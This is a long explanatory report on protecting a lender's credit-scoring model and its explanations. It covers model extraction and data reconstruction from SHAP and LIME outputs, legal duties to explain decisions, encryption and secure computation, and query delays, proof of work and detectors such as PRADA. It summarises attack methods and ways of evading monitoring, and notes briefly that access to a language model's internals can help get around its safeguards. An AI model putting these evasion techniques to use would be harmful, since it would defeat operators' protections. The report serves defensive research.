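Restricting outputs hides a model's weaknesses without repairing them. Goodfellow and Papernot illustrated this in 2017, in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, with a hypothetical image classifier that returns "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat". A tiny change to the picture shifts these numbers slightly, so an attacker can see which changes make "cat" more likely. If the operator makes the classifier return only "airplane", a tiny change has no visible effect and the attacker loses this guidance.

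Hiding a classifier's scores and returning only its labels does not change the classifier. It still mistakes the same altered airplane images for cats. An attacker can also regain the guidance the scores provided by training a surrogate model on the labels. Goodfellow and Papernot call this kind of defence gradient masking. If a lender hides its model's scores, the falsified applications that the model would approve become harder to find, but the model would still approve them.

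Attackers can recover explanations in much the same way. To reconstruct private images, Zhao and colleagues trained a surrogate model on the attacker's own data and computed explanations for its predictions. They then trained a second network to produce these explanations from the predictions alone. During the attack, this network estimated an explanation from each of the target's predictions, and a third network used the estimate to reconstruct the image.

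Oksuz and colleagues found similar results for other attacks. Yan and colleagues copied image classifiers that gave no explanations by deriving their own, which provided part of the advantage of official ones. Ma and colleagues performed membership inference on services that returned only labels, with a cap of 500 queries, which they chose using their own estimates of feature importance. The attack identified some training records with high precision, but it did so by concentrating on the most vulnerable ones and ignoring the rest.

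Sometimes an attacker doesn't need a surrogate to get restricted information, because the information isn't specific to the model. For example, an operator might reasonably withhold the LIME thresholds that *AUTOLYCUS* used. By default, LIME sets these thresholds at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of each numerical feature in a reference dataset, so they depend on the borrowers' data, not on where the model changes its decision. A competitor can calculate the quartiles of income and debt from its own loan records.

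Magara and colleagues found that LIME's thresholds raised the fidelity of a copied model by up to 41 percentage points on data with continuous features. But thresholds that the attacker calculated from similar data helped about as much. Most of the benefit remained even when the attacker calculated them from only the handful of records used to start the attack.

They then built an attack, also called CUTPURSE, that never requests an explanation. It calculates its own thresholds, mixes values from different records to cover more of the input space, and searches between pairs of records with opposite predictions to find the decision boundary. On data with continuous features, the fidelity of its copies was 16.3 points higher than that of *AUTOLYCUS* without LIME's thresholds and 7.0 points higher than that of *AUTOLYCUS* with them. These figures don't show how much the thresholds help, since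 the new attack also has a better search method, but they do show that an attack using only predictions can beat an older one that uses explanations.

CUTPURSE had three advantages that the lender's attackers might lack: the target returned probabilities, the attacker had data from the same population, and the copy was the same type of model as the target. The lender returns only a decision, so its model may be harder to copy. But an attacker can search between an approved and a refused application using only decisions, and a competitor in the same market probably has similar borrowers.

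Similar models can also share weaknesses even when neither is a copy of the other. Gipiškis and colleagues describe attacks developed on an open model that also work on a closed one, despite the provider's access controls. In credit, a fraudster might practise on a public scoring model or on one trained with leaked loan data. The lender would see only the final application, so it couldn't prevent this practice by restricting its own model's outputs.

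Access restriction fails most completely when the parameters are public. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can compute gradients, SHAP values or counterfactuals without asking the developer, who can't see the queries. Gipiškis and colleagues note that a developer can't withdraw such a model from use, and the same applies if someone leaks the parameters of a closed one. Developers sometimes make users accept terms before downloading, but this does little to stop anyone willing to break them. An operator that builds its service on an open model should therefore assume that attackers have white-box access to that model, even if the operator keeps its own additional training secret.

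The same catalogue lists misuse of interpretability techniques as a separate risk. Researchers have found that access to a language model's internals can help people get around its safeguards.

### What lenders must explain by law

Lenders have a legal duty to give applicants reasons for their decisions, which limits how far they can restrict explanations. The amount of detail they must give differs between the United States and the European Union.

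In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, generally require a lender that refuses credit to notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must either give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can request them. Citing the lender's internal policies or the applicant's failure to reach the required score is too vague. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, said that using a complex algorithm does not excuse a lender from giving specific reasons. That duty comes from Regulation B and does not depend on the circular.

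The notice can still be short, because the official commentary on Regulation B advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. The commentary also allows the lender to name a factor without explaining how or why it counted against the person, so "length of residence" is acceptable. One method it gives for choosing the reasons is to find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, which is close to what SHAP calculates. The lender could compute all 20 SHAP values internally, select the four factors that counted most against the applicant and send only their names. There are 4,845 ways to choose four factors from 20, so one notice reveals little about the exact weights. If the decision relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act adds other duties, including disclosure of the credit score used.

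EU law requires a fuller explanation. Under Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask an organisation for meaningful information about the logic behind decisions that are made solely by automated means and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment, and the company that made the assessment claimed that its method was a trade secret.

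The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a description of every step would not meet this standard, so the ruling gives applicants no general right to a model's parameters. By the same reasoning, a bare list of 20 SHAP values would probably be inadequate, though the Court did not consider that case.

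If the company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it can't automatically refuse to provide it. It must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. The Court also rejected a national rule that generally excluded access when it would compromise a trade secret. A lender can therefore argue that a detailed explanation would help people copy its model, but the authority or court decides whether that justifies withholding it.

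The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is essentially a counterfactual explanation, which creates a difficulty for security because, as *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* notes, making counterfactuals more useful to people can also make them more useful to attackers.

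How much a counterfactual reveals depends on its form. For a linear model, one exact nearest counterfactual reveals the whole boundary. The lender could instead change only one feature and tell an applicant, "We would have approved you with debts of $14,200." If this is the exact threshold, it gives one point on the boundary. With 20 features, an attacker would need 20 suitable explanations of this kind, rather than one, to determine the boundary. Saying "debts below about $15,000" also makes each point less precise. This would probably still tell the applicant what they need to know, although courts have not settled how much rounding is acceptable.

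The EU AI Act adds two duties that can conflict. It classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 15 requires providers to make high-risk systems resilient to attack, including inputs designed to cause mistakes and attacks on confidentiality. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right can apply even when an employee makes the final decision. It applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide it. A lender that builds and uses its own model has both duties.

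The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's article that month, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. It postponed the high-risk requirements for credit scoring, including Article 15, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 86 may still apply from the original date because it is in a different chapter, even though the rules that define high-risk systems apply only later. The lender gains little from this uncertainty, because its GDPR duties already apply.

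A lender can therefore satisfy the law with a general reason that leaves out the numbers. In the US, naming the specific factors is normally enough. In the EU, the lender would also have to explain how the model used the applicant's data, and perhaps what would have changed the result. A vague reason such as "you did not meet our criteria" is not enough in either place.

These duties also concern actual decisions about actual people. They don't require the lender to explain hypothetical applications or to send explanations instantly to a broker's software. The lender can return decisions through its automated service and send the reasons separately to applicants whose identity it has checked. A dishonest broker would then need refused clients who are willing to share their letters, which is much harder to arrange than a thousand invented applications. Restricting access in this way removes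 most of the supply of explanations without denying them to the people who have a right to them. This is the strongest practical argument for restricting access, although the letters still need protection.

### The cost to auditors and researchers

A short written reason that serves an applicant well may not be any use to an auditor. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a lender's model relies on a substitute for race, such as postcode. If the lender's notices list debt and job history, the auditor can't tell from them whether those factors drove the decisions. Gipiškis and colleagues describe methods that manipulate explanations to leave out a sensitive attribute and show acceptable ones instead. To rule this out, the auditor has to run explanation methods on the model itself, which requires access that the lender denies to almost everyone else.

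Giving auditors that access makes a leak more likely and harder to trace, because more people can open the parameters. The lender can reduce the risk by having auditors work on its own machines without taking copies away, but this also lets it decide which tools they use and how long they have. Gipiškis and colleagues warn about conflicts of interest when developers choose their own auditors, and about companies that don't cooperate fully. They suggest early access for outside auditors whom the developer has not selected. Article 74 of the EU AI Act also lets market surveillance authorities examine the documentation and training data of high-risk systems, and their source code under stricter conditions.

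Independent researchers usually have no such right. Carlini and colleagues extracted parameters only from OpenAI models, because these were the only commercial models they could get permission to attack in advance. At OpenAI's request, they did not publish the value of h for the gpt-3.5-turbo models. Withholding it was responsible, given that OpenAI had cooperated, but the company thereby influenced both which models the researchers tested and what the public learned.

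The lender's restrictions would also hinder a researcher who suspected it of discrimination. With only decisions to go on, the researcher would have to submit many pairs of invented applications that differed in only one detail. To the lender, this would look much like a broker trying to copy the model.

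## Encrypting models, traffic and stored explanations

Once the lender has decided who may see its explanations, it has to stop everyone else from reading them. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Encrypting stored files protects them from a thief who copies a disk or a backup. Encrypting traffic protects a report from anyone who intercepts it between the lender and the applicant. With more effort, the lender can also keep data encrypted during computation, so that whoever runs the servers can't read it.

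None of this stops a customer from attacking the model, because a broker has to be able to read an explanation to use it. If the lender's model is linear, a broker can work out all 20 weights from two reports with exact SHAP values, however well the lender encrypted the reports in transit. Encryption helps against people who get hold of an explanation meant for someone else.

### Reconstructing an applicant's data from a report

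*Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values* (Luo, Jiang and Xiao, 2022) presents two ways to reconstruct a person's data from a stolen report of Shapley values, the quantities that SHAP estimates.

In one attack, the attacker already has records of similar people. They submit these records to the service, collect the Shapley values, and train a small neural network to predict a record's features from its Shapley values. They then run the network on the stolen report to estimate the features behind it.

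The other attack needs no records. The attacker submits random inputs and, for each feature, selects those whose Shapley value is close to the one in the stolen report. If these inputs also have similar values for the feature itself, the attacker uses them to estimate the victim's value, and otherwise skips that feature. This works because the Shapley value of an important feature often rises or falls roughly in line with the feature's value.

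About 100 queries were enough for either attack. When the attacker had similar records, the average error was about 10% of a feature's range. If applicants' incomes ranged from zero to $200,000, that would be an error of $20,000. Without similar records, the attack recovered roughly 30% or more of the features, with an average error of 14%. The attacks were more accurate for the features most important to the model's output. On a dataset of credit-card clients, the error was 6% for the feature most closely related to the output and 28% for one of the least related.

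Luo and colleagues tested the explanation tools of Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and IBM. They trained the models themselves and ran IBM's software on their own machine, so the experiments show what such explanations reveal, not that anyone had stolen real ones. The attack was also specific to Shapley values. On the Adult data, its error was 8% with Shapley values and 19% with LIME explanations. Guessing from similar people's records also gave an error of 19%.

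Making the report less detailed did not reliably help. Rounding each Shapley value to one of five levels had little effect on the attacker with similar records. With 20 features, five levels still allow about 95 trillion different reports, so two applicants will rarely have the same one. Releasing values for only the most important features protected the features left out, but the attacker recovered the features with released values just as accurately. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to prevent overfitting, made the attacks more accurate because it smoothed the model's decision boundary.

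A lender's letter that lists four reasons without numbers doesn't contain the values these attacks need. But the lender may still keep the full SHAP values for its analysts, and some tools print the applicant's data next to the explanation. Anyone who steals such a report can read that data directly.

Oksuz and colleagues therefore recommend treating stored reports as sensitive data. The lender would encrypt them in storage and in transit, require a login to open them, delete them after a fixed period and log every access. It could also show applicants their reports on its website instead of sending them by email.

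Each of these controls covers a different kind of theft. Storage encryption stops a thief who copies a backup, if the lender keeps the key elsewhere. It does not stop a thief who logs in with an analyst's password, because the system decrypts reports for anyone with permission. An audit log might show that the analyst's account opened 3,000 reports in one night, but only after the thief has them.

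Deleting stored explanations early leaves less for an attacker to steal. Luo and colleagues suggest extending the "right to be forgotten" to explanations. In the US, Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep applications and statements of reasons for 25 months, but a lender may be able to delete the full SHAP values sooner if they don't form part of that record. Once an applicant has downloaded a report or forwarded it to a debt adviser, the lender can no longer encrypt, delete or monitor that copy.

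### Stolen model files

The lender should also encrypt the file containing its model's parameters, since anyone who steals an unencrypted copy gains white-box access. But the server normally has to decrypt the parameters to run the model, and an intruder who controls the server can then copy them from memory.

Models on customers' devices are harder to protect. Suppose the lender builds its model into a phone app so that brokers can get decisions offline. The app needs the encrypted model and some way to obtain the key. A skilled broker who controls the phone can wait for the app to decrypt the model and then copy it. Encryption discourages casual copying, but the lender can keep the file from the broker only by keeping the model on the server.

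Operators can also try to make a stolen model file less useful. *SpanKey* (2026) proposes a network that depends on secret values, which the operator stores separately from the parameters and feeds into the layers during use. The scheme offers no cryptographic guarantee, and the paper describes feasible ways for a thief who has the parameters to do without the secret values.

### Computing on data the server cannot read

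Encryption in transit normally ends at the server, where the provider can read each query. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) points out that this gives providers of language models direct access to any personal or commercial information in a prompt. The lender would have the same problem if it bought scores from an outside company and did not want that company to see applicants' debts.

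Homomorphic encryption lets the scoring company calculate a score without decrypting the application. The lender creates a public key for encrypting and a secret key for decrypting, and keeps the secret key. It encrypts an applicant's 20 features and sends them to the company. If the model is linear, the company multiplies each encrypted feature by its weight, adds the results and returns the encrypted score for the lender to decrypt. The company doesn't see the features or the score, and the lender doesn't see the model file. However, exact SHAP values returned in the same way would still reveal the weights to the lender.

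Twenty multiplications are manageable, but large neural networks are much harder to run this way because the company has to express the entire network as additions, multiplications and rotations of encrypted lists. Encrypted data also takes up much more space. According to *AEGIS* (2026), the encrypted values and the model's encoded weights quickly outgrow the memory of a single graphics processor (GPU) as inputs get longer.

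In *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (September 2026), a model that analyses genetic sequences took 1.86 hours to process one encrypted input of 103 tokens on a single high-end GPU. This was a single run without a network connection, and the tokens were converted into numbers before encryption.

*CipherGenome* (2026) reports a much faster design, which processed 1,024 tokens in 6.85 seconds on two newer GPUs. The customer's computer does part of the work, and the two sides exchange 8.94 megabytes per token, or about 9 gigabytes for the whole input. Sending that much data over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take more than a minute, about ten times the reported processing time. The two papers used different models and methods, so their times are not directly comparable, but neither design is ready for a busy public service.

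Secure multi-party computation divides the data among several servers. If an applicant earns $52,000 and the model gives income a weight of 3 per thousand dollars, the lender splits 52 into two numbers, such as 80 and −28, and sends one to each server. The servers multiply their numbers by 3 and return 240 and −84, which the lender adds to get 156, the same as 3 × 52. Real systems choose the split at random from a very large range, so neither server can learn anything about the income from its number alone. More elaborate protocols split the model's weights too.

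No server has a key to the data, but servers that combine their numbers can recover it, so the lender needs independent companies to run them. The servers can do additions without communicating, but they have to exchange messages for many other steps, so a slow network can delay the whole calculation.

A trusted execution environment relies on hardware instead. It is a protected area of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, explain that it can conceal the program, its input and its output, and certify which program produced a result. Using one typically involves these steps:

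1. The scoring company loads its program and model into the protected area.
2. The processor signs a statement identifying the program, using a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
3. The lender checks the signature and sends an application that only this program can decrypt.
4. The program decrypts the application inside the protected area, calculates the score and encrypts it for the lender.

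The owner of the machine sees only encrypted memory. The processor works on readable data internally, so this method avoids most of the extra computation that homomorphic encryption requires. The lender could also use it to run its own model on a rented server without revealing the model to the cloud provider.

The lender then has to trust the chip's design and its manufacturer. In 2025, researchers broke the protection of several widely used server chips by attaching inexpensive equipment between the processor and its memory. The chips always encrypted the same data at the same address into the same scrambled text, which helped the researchers recognise repeated values and recover secrets. In some cases they obtained signing keys that an attacker could use to falsely certify that a program was running in a protected area. These attacks required physical access to the machine, which chip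 makers generally exclude from their security promises. They therefore matter much more to a lender that distrusts the data centre's staff than to one that worries about remote intruders.

### The conflict with monitoring

A provider that can't read its customers' queries can't inspect them for signs of an attack. With homomorphic encryption, the scoring company would see which account sent a query and when, so it could still limit the number of queries. But it could not see that somebody had submitted 100 random applications to prepare for the attack by Luo and colleagues. The lender also couldn't use homomorphic encryption for applicants who send it their own encrypted data, since it would not know which loans it had approved.

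The other methods allow some inspection. Servers in a multi-party computation could run a detector as part of the joint calculation, though this would require more computation. In a trusted execution environment, a monitoring program could read the queries inside the protected area and send out only a warning. Customers could use the signed statement to confirm which monitoring program was running, but they would still have to trust its rules about what to report.

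### Secret keys as a defence against evasion

Some researchers use secret keys to make a model harder to fool. The key changes how the model processes an input, so an attacker without the key can't calculate which alterations to the input would produce a wrong answer.

MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings*, describe the usual procedure for images. The operator divides every training image into small square blocks and uses the key to choose one reordering of the pixel values within a block. The operator applies this reordering to every block and trains the classifier on the scrambled images. When a customer submits an image, the server scrambles it the same way before classifying it.

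*Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification* (2020) reports that an early version of the defence has n! possible keys for a block of n pixels, or about 21 trillion for a 4-by-4 block. Its successor, *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020), also tested adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. These attacks used guessed keys, combined the results of 30 keys, or trained a substitute model with the attacker's own key. The defence appeared to withstand all of them.

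Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, then broke this defence without finding the key, so the number of possible keys made no difference. They assumed that the attacker had the classifier's parameters and training data. They kept the parameters fixed and trained a replacement for the secret scrambling step until the classifier labelled ordinary images correctly. They then calculated gradients through the replacement and used them to alter images, which reduced the defended classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 97% to zero.

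Rusu and colleagues also proposed their own keyed defence, which converts each image into the internal values of a small neural network. Guessing the key did not work, since none of 100,000 random keys gave an accuracy above 57%, compared with 93% for the correct one. Attacks prepared on an ordinary classifier left the accuracy at 82%, but combining attacks from many models reduced it to 37%, and the replacement method reduced it to 35%. The replacement also restored 95% accuracy on unaltered images, so the key would not have stopped a thief from using the stolen model. Rusu and colleagues did not claim that their classifier was robust.

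In their later design, MaungMaung and colleagues keep the classifier's first and last layers secret along with the keys. Under one set of attacks on ImageNet, the defended classifier was about 65% accurate, compared with zero for the undefended model, but its accuracy on ordinary images fell from 80% to 72%. Their own adaptive attacks succeeded on at most 15% of images. They still call for more adaptive testing, which seems wise given what happened to the earlier version.

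Using several keys helps only while most of them stay secret. *Enhanced Security against Adversarial Examples Using a Random Ensemble* (2023) combined four models with different keys and selected among them at random. One gradient-based attack failed when the attacker knew at most one key. When the attacker knew all four, random selection gave almost no extra protection against that attack, although it did help against a query-based one.

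Gmail uses a defence that relies on a secret key. Google's Magika model identifies the type of an email attachment so that Gmail can send it to a suitable malware scanner. Google had published the same parameters that Gmail used, which gave attackers white-box access. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) found that changing 13 bytes of a malicious file fooled Magika in 90% of cases. They then developed a version that uses the standard cipher AES and a secret key to transform the file's bytes before classifying them, and Gmail deployed it. Against this version, a well-resourced attacker who changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time.

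Part of this improvement probably comes from hiding the production model, since the first attacker had its exact parameters and the second did not. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that malware authors can also change more than 50 bytes if the file still works. The researchers aim to make the attack difficult enough that the classifier is no longer the weakest part of the system, which is more realistic than preventing evasion altogether.

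A secret key gives less protection against attackers who can query the service. The server applies the correct key to every input, so attackers can alter a file, see the answer and try again without knowing the key. If the service also returned the gradient for the original input, attackers could use it to work out which changes to make, which would largely defeat the purpose of the key.

### Which threats encryption stops

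The table assumes that keys stay secret. Multi-party computation would have the same entries as homomorphic encryption if the servers encrypted their traffic and did not share their data with each other.

| Threat | Storage encryption | Transit encryption | Homomorphic encryption | Trusted execution | Secret-key transformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer copies the model using explanations | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
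| An eavesdropper intercepts a report | No effect | Stops | Stops | Stops | No effect |
| A thief copies the provider's backup of reports | Stops | No effect | Stops | No effect | No effect |
| A thief opens an applicant's mailbox | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| A thief copies the model file from a server's disk | Stops | No effect | No effect | No effect | Slows |
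| A phone's owner extracts the model from an app | Slows | No effect | No effect | Slows | No effect |
| Data-centre staff read applicants' data during computation | No effect | No effect | Stops | Slows | No effect |
| An attacker prepares an evasion attack on a surrogate model | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Slows |
| An attacker refines an evasion attack through queries | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Slows at best |

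## Delaying, limiting and monitoring queries

Encryption doesn't stop a customer from querying a model to copy or fool it. The lender can make such an attack slower or more expensive by delaying its answers, capping the number of queries, charging for them, or making callers do some computation first. It can also monitor queries for signs of an attack. These controls all work best against attacks that need many queries.

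### Delays and quotas

Suppose an attack needs Q queries, the service takes t seconds to answer each one, and the attacker uses n accounts in parallel. The attack then takes about

T = Q·t/n

With a 60-second delay per query, an attacker using one account needs about 17 hours to make 1,000 queries and 10 minutes to make ten. Spreading the 1,000 queries over 20 accounts reduces the time to 50 minutes.

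A delay therefore gives the least protection where explanations save the most queries. If explanations cut an attack from 1,000 queries to 10, the lender would have to make every customer wait 100 minutes per answer to make the attack take the same 17 hours.

The formula holds only if each account must wait for an answer before sending its next query. If the service accepts new queries in the meantime, a broker can send all 1,000 at once and receive every answer a minute later. The lender also has to limit how many unanswered queries an account may have.

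Extra accounts help less when the attacker needs earlier answers to choose later queries. If each answer is delayed by time t, an attack that sends its queries in r successive rounds takes at least r·t, regardless of the number of accounts. For example, if the 1,000 queries are sent in 20 rounds of 50, a 60-second delay makes the attack last at least 20 minutes. An attacker who chooses all the inputs in advance needs only one round.

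A quota limits the total number of queries rather than their speed. If each account may send q queries a month, an attack that needs Q queries and uses n accounts takes about Q/(q·n) months. The lender can base the limit on past use, since honest customers notice nothing until they reach it. The lender could also set a separate, lower quota for explanations, such as 50 reports a month for a broker who may request 1,000 decisions. But any quota that allows ordinary work also allows the two exact SHAP reports that reveal a linear model's weights.

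Published query counts can also give a false sense of safety, because they show only how many queries the best attack so far needed. In *Beyond Indistinguishability*, Liu and colleagues set a stricter standard for language models: any attacker with black-box access must need at least 2ᵇ queries on average to make the model output a protected passage from its training data. If b is 20, that is about a million queries, which would take 12 days at one query a second, or about 15 hours over 20 accounts. A similar minimum for explanation-guided attacks would let the lender estimate how long a delay would hold off an attacker, but this definition covers only text that a language model reproduces.

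### How much time gradient explanations save

MEGEX, which uses gradient explanations to generate its own queries, shows the effect of explanations on a much larger scale. Its query-generating network learns to produce images for which the copy and the target give different answers, because these improve the copy most. DFME, an earlier attack, does not use explanations, so it must estimate the gradients from the target's answers to slightly altered images.

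On CIFAR-10, MEGEX needed 2.5 million queries to reach the 81.13% accuracy that DFME reached with 20 million. With 20 million queries, MEGEX reached 91.61%, according to Oksuz and colleagues. At one query a second on one account, 2.5 million queries take 29 days and 20 million take 231 days. The table shows the times with a 60-second delay.

| Queries needed | One account | 20 accounts |
|---|---|---|
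| 10 | 10 minutes | 1 minute |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 50 minutes |
| 2.5 million (MEGEX) | 4.8 years | 87 days |
| 20 million (DFME) | 38 years | 1.9 years |

Either attack would be impractical under the lender's quota of 1,000 queries a month, since even the faster one would take a single account 208 years. Delays and quotas therefore protect well against attackers who have to invent their inputs. A competitor with its own loan records is a greater threat to the lender because it needs far fewer queries.

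The saving also depends on the type of explanation. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped MEGEX on pictures of clothing and house numbers but were less effective on CIFAR-10. An operator therefore can't tell from these results whether its own explanations would make an attack eight times faster.

### What delays cost honest users

An attacker can leave a program running overnight, but honest customers are often waiting for the answer. With a 60-second delay on each query, a broker who tries ten loan amounts while a client waits would need ten minutes. A delay that long is unworkable for some other services, such as fraud checks on card payments, where a shop needs the result within seconds.

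The lender could give a broker the decision immediately and the explanation the next day, well within the 30 days that US law generally allows for notifying a refused applicant. This would slow an attack like *AUTOLYCUS*, in which the attacker uses each explanation to choose the next queries, because every round would take a day. It would not affect attacks that use decisions alone, and an attacker who chooses all the inputs in advance would wait only one day in total.

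Delaying explanations also gives the lender time to check requests before answering them. It can look through each day's requests in the evening and hold back the explanations for a suspicious batch. Delays suit lending better than medicine, where a doctor may need to see why a model flagged a scan before deciding what to do next.

### Prices and proof of work

Commercial machine-learning services typically charge for each query (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025, *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*). An attacker can shorten a delay by spreading queries across several accounts, but at a flat price per query the total cost stays the same. If the lender charged 10 cents per explanation, 10 queries would cost $1, 1,000 would cost $100 and MEGEX's 2.5 million would cost $250,000. The first two sums would hardly deter a competitor who wants a working credit model.

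Charging heavy users more per query would make a long attack more expensive, but attackers could avoid the higher price by splitting their queries between accounts. They could also open more accounts to get more free trials. The lender can't use prices to restrict the explanations it owes to applicants, since people can normally exercise their GDPR right of access for free.

Proof of work requires callers to do extra computation instead of paying money. In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022) make callers solve a puzzle before they can read an answer. The server sends a string of characters, and the caller must find an ending for it so that the hash of the whole string starts with k zeros in binary. A hash is a fixed-length, random-looking number computed from any data, so the caller can only guess. The search takes 2ᵏ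 guesses on average, doubling with each additional zero, while the server can check the result with one calculation.

Dziedzic and colleagues make puzzles harder for accounts whose queries seem to reveal more, so that honest customers don't suffer as much as attackers. They estimate how much each query reveals with a calculation from differential privacy. They divide the training data among many "teacher" models (250 in some tests and 50 in others) and compare the teachers' predictions for the query. Its privacy cost is low if the teachers agree, because the answer then reveals little about the data behind any one of them, and higher if they disagree.

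The server keeps a running total for each account and compares it with the total for a typical customer who has sent the same number of queries. The time needed to solve the puzzle grows exponentially with the gap between the two totals. In the experiments, a gap of 100 units roughly doubled this time, and by the same formula a gap of 1,000 would multiply it by about 1,760.

The table shows results for CIFAR-10, where the attackers' images made a large difference.

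| Source of the images | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of images as the training data (typical customer) | 9,000 | 148 seconds | 182 seconds | 66% |
| Same kind of images, with a more efficient training method | 8,000 | 132 seconds | 163 seconds | 92% |
| Photographs from a different dataset | 30,000 | 8 minutes | 24 hours | 88% |
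| Invented images | 20 million | 3.7 days | 34 days | 87% |

Puzzles made the attack with photographs from another dataset 174 times slower and the attack with invented images about nine times slower. But they delayed the attacker with realistic images by only about half a minute, and that attacker made the best copy. Its queries look like those of an honest customer, so they get similarly easy puzzles. The lender's competitor would get easy puzzles for the same reason.

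Some honest brokers might get harder puzzles. If a broker specialises in clients unlike the lender's past borrowers, such as people who recently arrived in the country, the teachers would probably disagree more often about those clients. The broker would then have to do more computation than others for the same service.

A 24-hour attack would also cost only about $1.20 in computation if a processor core rents for about 5 cents an hour. An attacker could rent 24 cores and finish in about an hour, as long as the service accepts several queries at once. Dziedzic and colleagues acknowledge that customers with faster hardware solve the puzzles sooner and that the puzzles use extra energy. As an alternative, they suggest having a secure processor certify that the caller has waited for a set time.

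Dziedzic and colleagues also tested attackers who chose queries with a low privacy cost. These attackers had to do at least as much puzzle-solving work as a typical customer, and in most cases their copies were less accurate than copies made with random queries. The experiments did not include attackers with many accounts, who could keep each account's running total low. The researchers propose setting the puzzle for each query separately to prevent this, but leave testing to future work.

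The privacy measure reflects only what the predicted label reveals, so two exact SHAP reports would count the same as two ordinary decisions, although they can reveal far more. An operator that returns explanations would need a different way to measure what each one reveals.

### Detecting extraction from the pattern of queries

An operator can also monitor queries for patterns that suggest an attack. *PRADA* (2018), by Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, presents a detector of the same name that examines a customer's queries as a group. For each new query, it measures the distance to the nearest earlier query that the model put in the same class. For honest customers, these distances tend to follow a roughly normal distribution. But many extraction attacks generate new inputs by changing old ones by a fixed amount, so the same distances recur.

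Once it has more than 100 distances, PRADA discards extreme values and applies the Shapiro–Wilk test, a standard test of how closely data fit a normal distribution. The test produces a number between 0 and 1, and PRADA raises an alarm if that number falls below a threshold the operator chooses.

On a model that recognises handwritten digits, PRADA detected two attacks after 120 and 130 queries and a third, much slower one after 5,560. It raised no false alarms for simulated honest customers. On a model that recognises German traffic signs, the threshold that avoided false alarms missed one of the four attacks. A stricter threshold caught all four, with false alarms in 0.1% of blocks of 50 honest queries. That figure excludes a simulated car that photographed each sign repeatedly as it approached and triggered many false alarms. A broker who tries several loan amounts for the same client might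 look similar.

Early detection doesn't necessarily prevent a useful copy. In the strongest attack on the digit model, the attacker began with 100 real images and then switched to generated ones. The detector PRADA raised the alarm soon after the switch, but by then the attacker could already train a copy with an agreement score of 83%. More than 100,000 queries would have raised this only to 98%.

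Juuti and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows how the detector works and hides useful queries among harmless-looking ones. They estimated that this attacker would need at least three to ten extra queries for each useful one, which makes a quota more effective. An attack on the digit model that originally needed 1,600 queries would need at least 6,364, which would take more than six months on one account limited to 1,000 queries a month.

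PRADA is much weaker against attackers who don't generate inputs by modifying earlier ones. *D-ADD* (2025) found it unsuitable for detecting several more general copying attacks, including DFME and one that queries the target with real images from another dataset. MEGEX builds on DFME, so PRADA might well miss it too.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even with a low false-alarm rate, most alarms can be false if attackers are rare. Suppose the lender has 1,000 broker accounts, five of them run by attackers, and each account sends 1,000 queries a month. Assume a detector catches all five attackers and has the traffic-sign test's 0.1% false-alarm rate on each block of 50 queries.

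An honest broker sends 20 such blocks a month. If false alarms occur independently, the chance of at least one in a month is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. The lender would flag about 20 of its 995 honest brokers along with the five attackers, so only about 20% of the flagged accounts would belong to attackers. At a threshold with a false-alarm rate of 0.6% per block, it would flag about 113 honest brokers, and only 4% of the flagged accounts would belong to attackers.

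Closing every flagged account would mostly punish honest customers. The lender could instead stop sending a flagged broker detailed explanations, slow down the account's queries and have someone review it. A broker flagged by mistake would then face some inconvenience but could still do business with the lender. However, the reviews take staff time, and the flagged brokers may be the ones with the most unusual clients.

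### Detecting near-duplicate queries

To fool a model by trial and error, an attacker usually has to submit many slightly different versions of the same input. Each version may look harmless, so a detector that examines queries one at a time can miss the attack. A stateful detector stores past queries and compares each new one with them.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed detecting attacks by comparing each new query with the same account's earlier ones. They used a neural network to place similar images close together, then calculated the average distance from the new query to its 50 nearest neighbours. A very small average suggests that the customer is submitting variations of one image. They flagged queries whose average fell below a threshold, which they set so that about 0.1% of ordinary images would be flagged.

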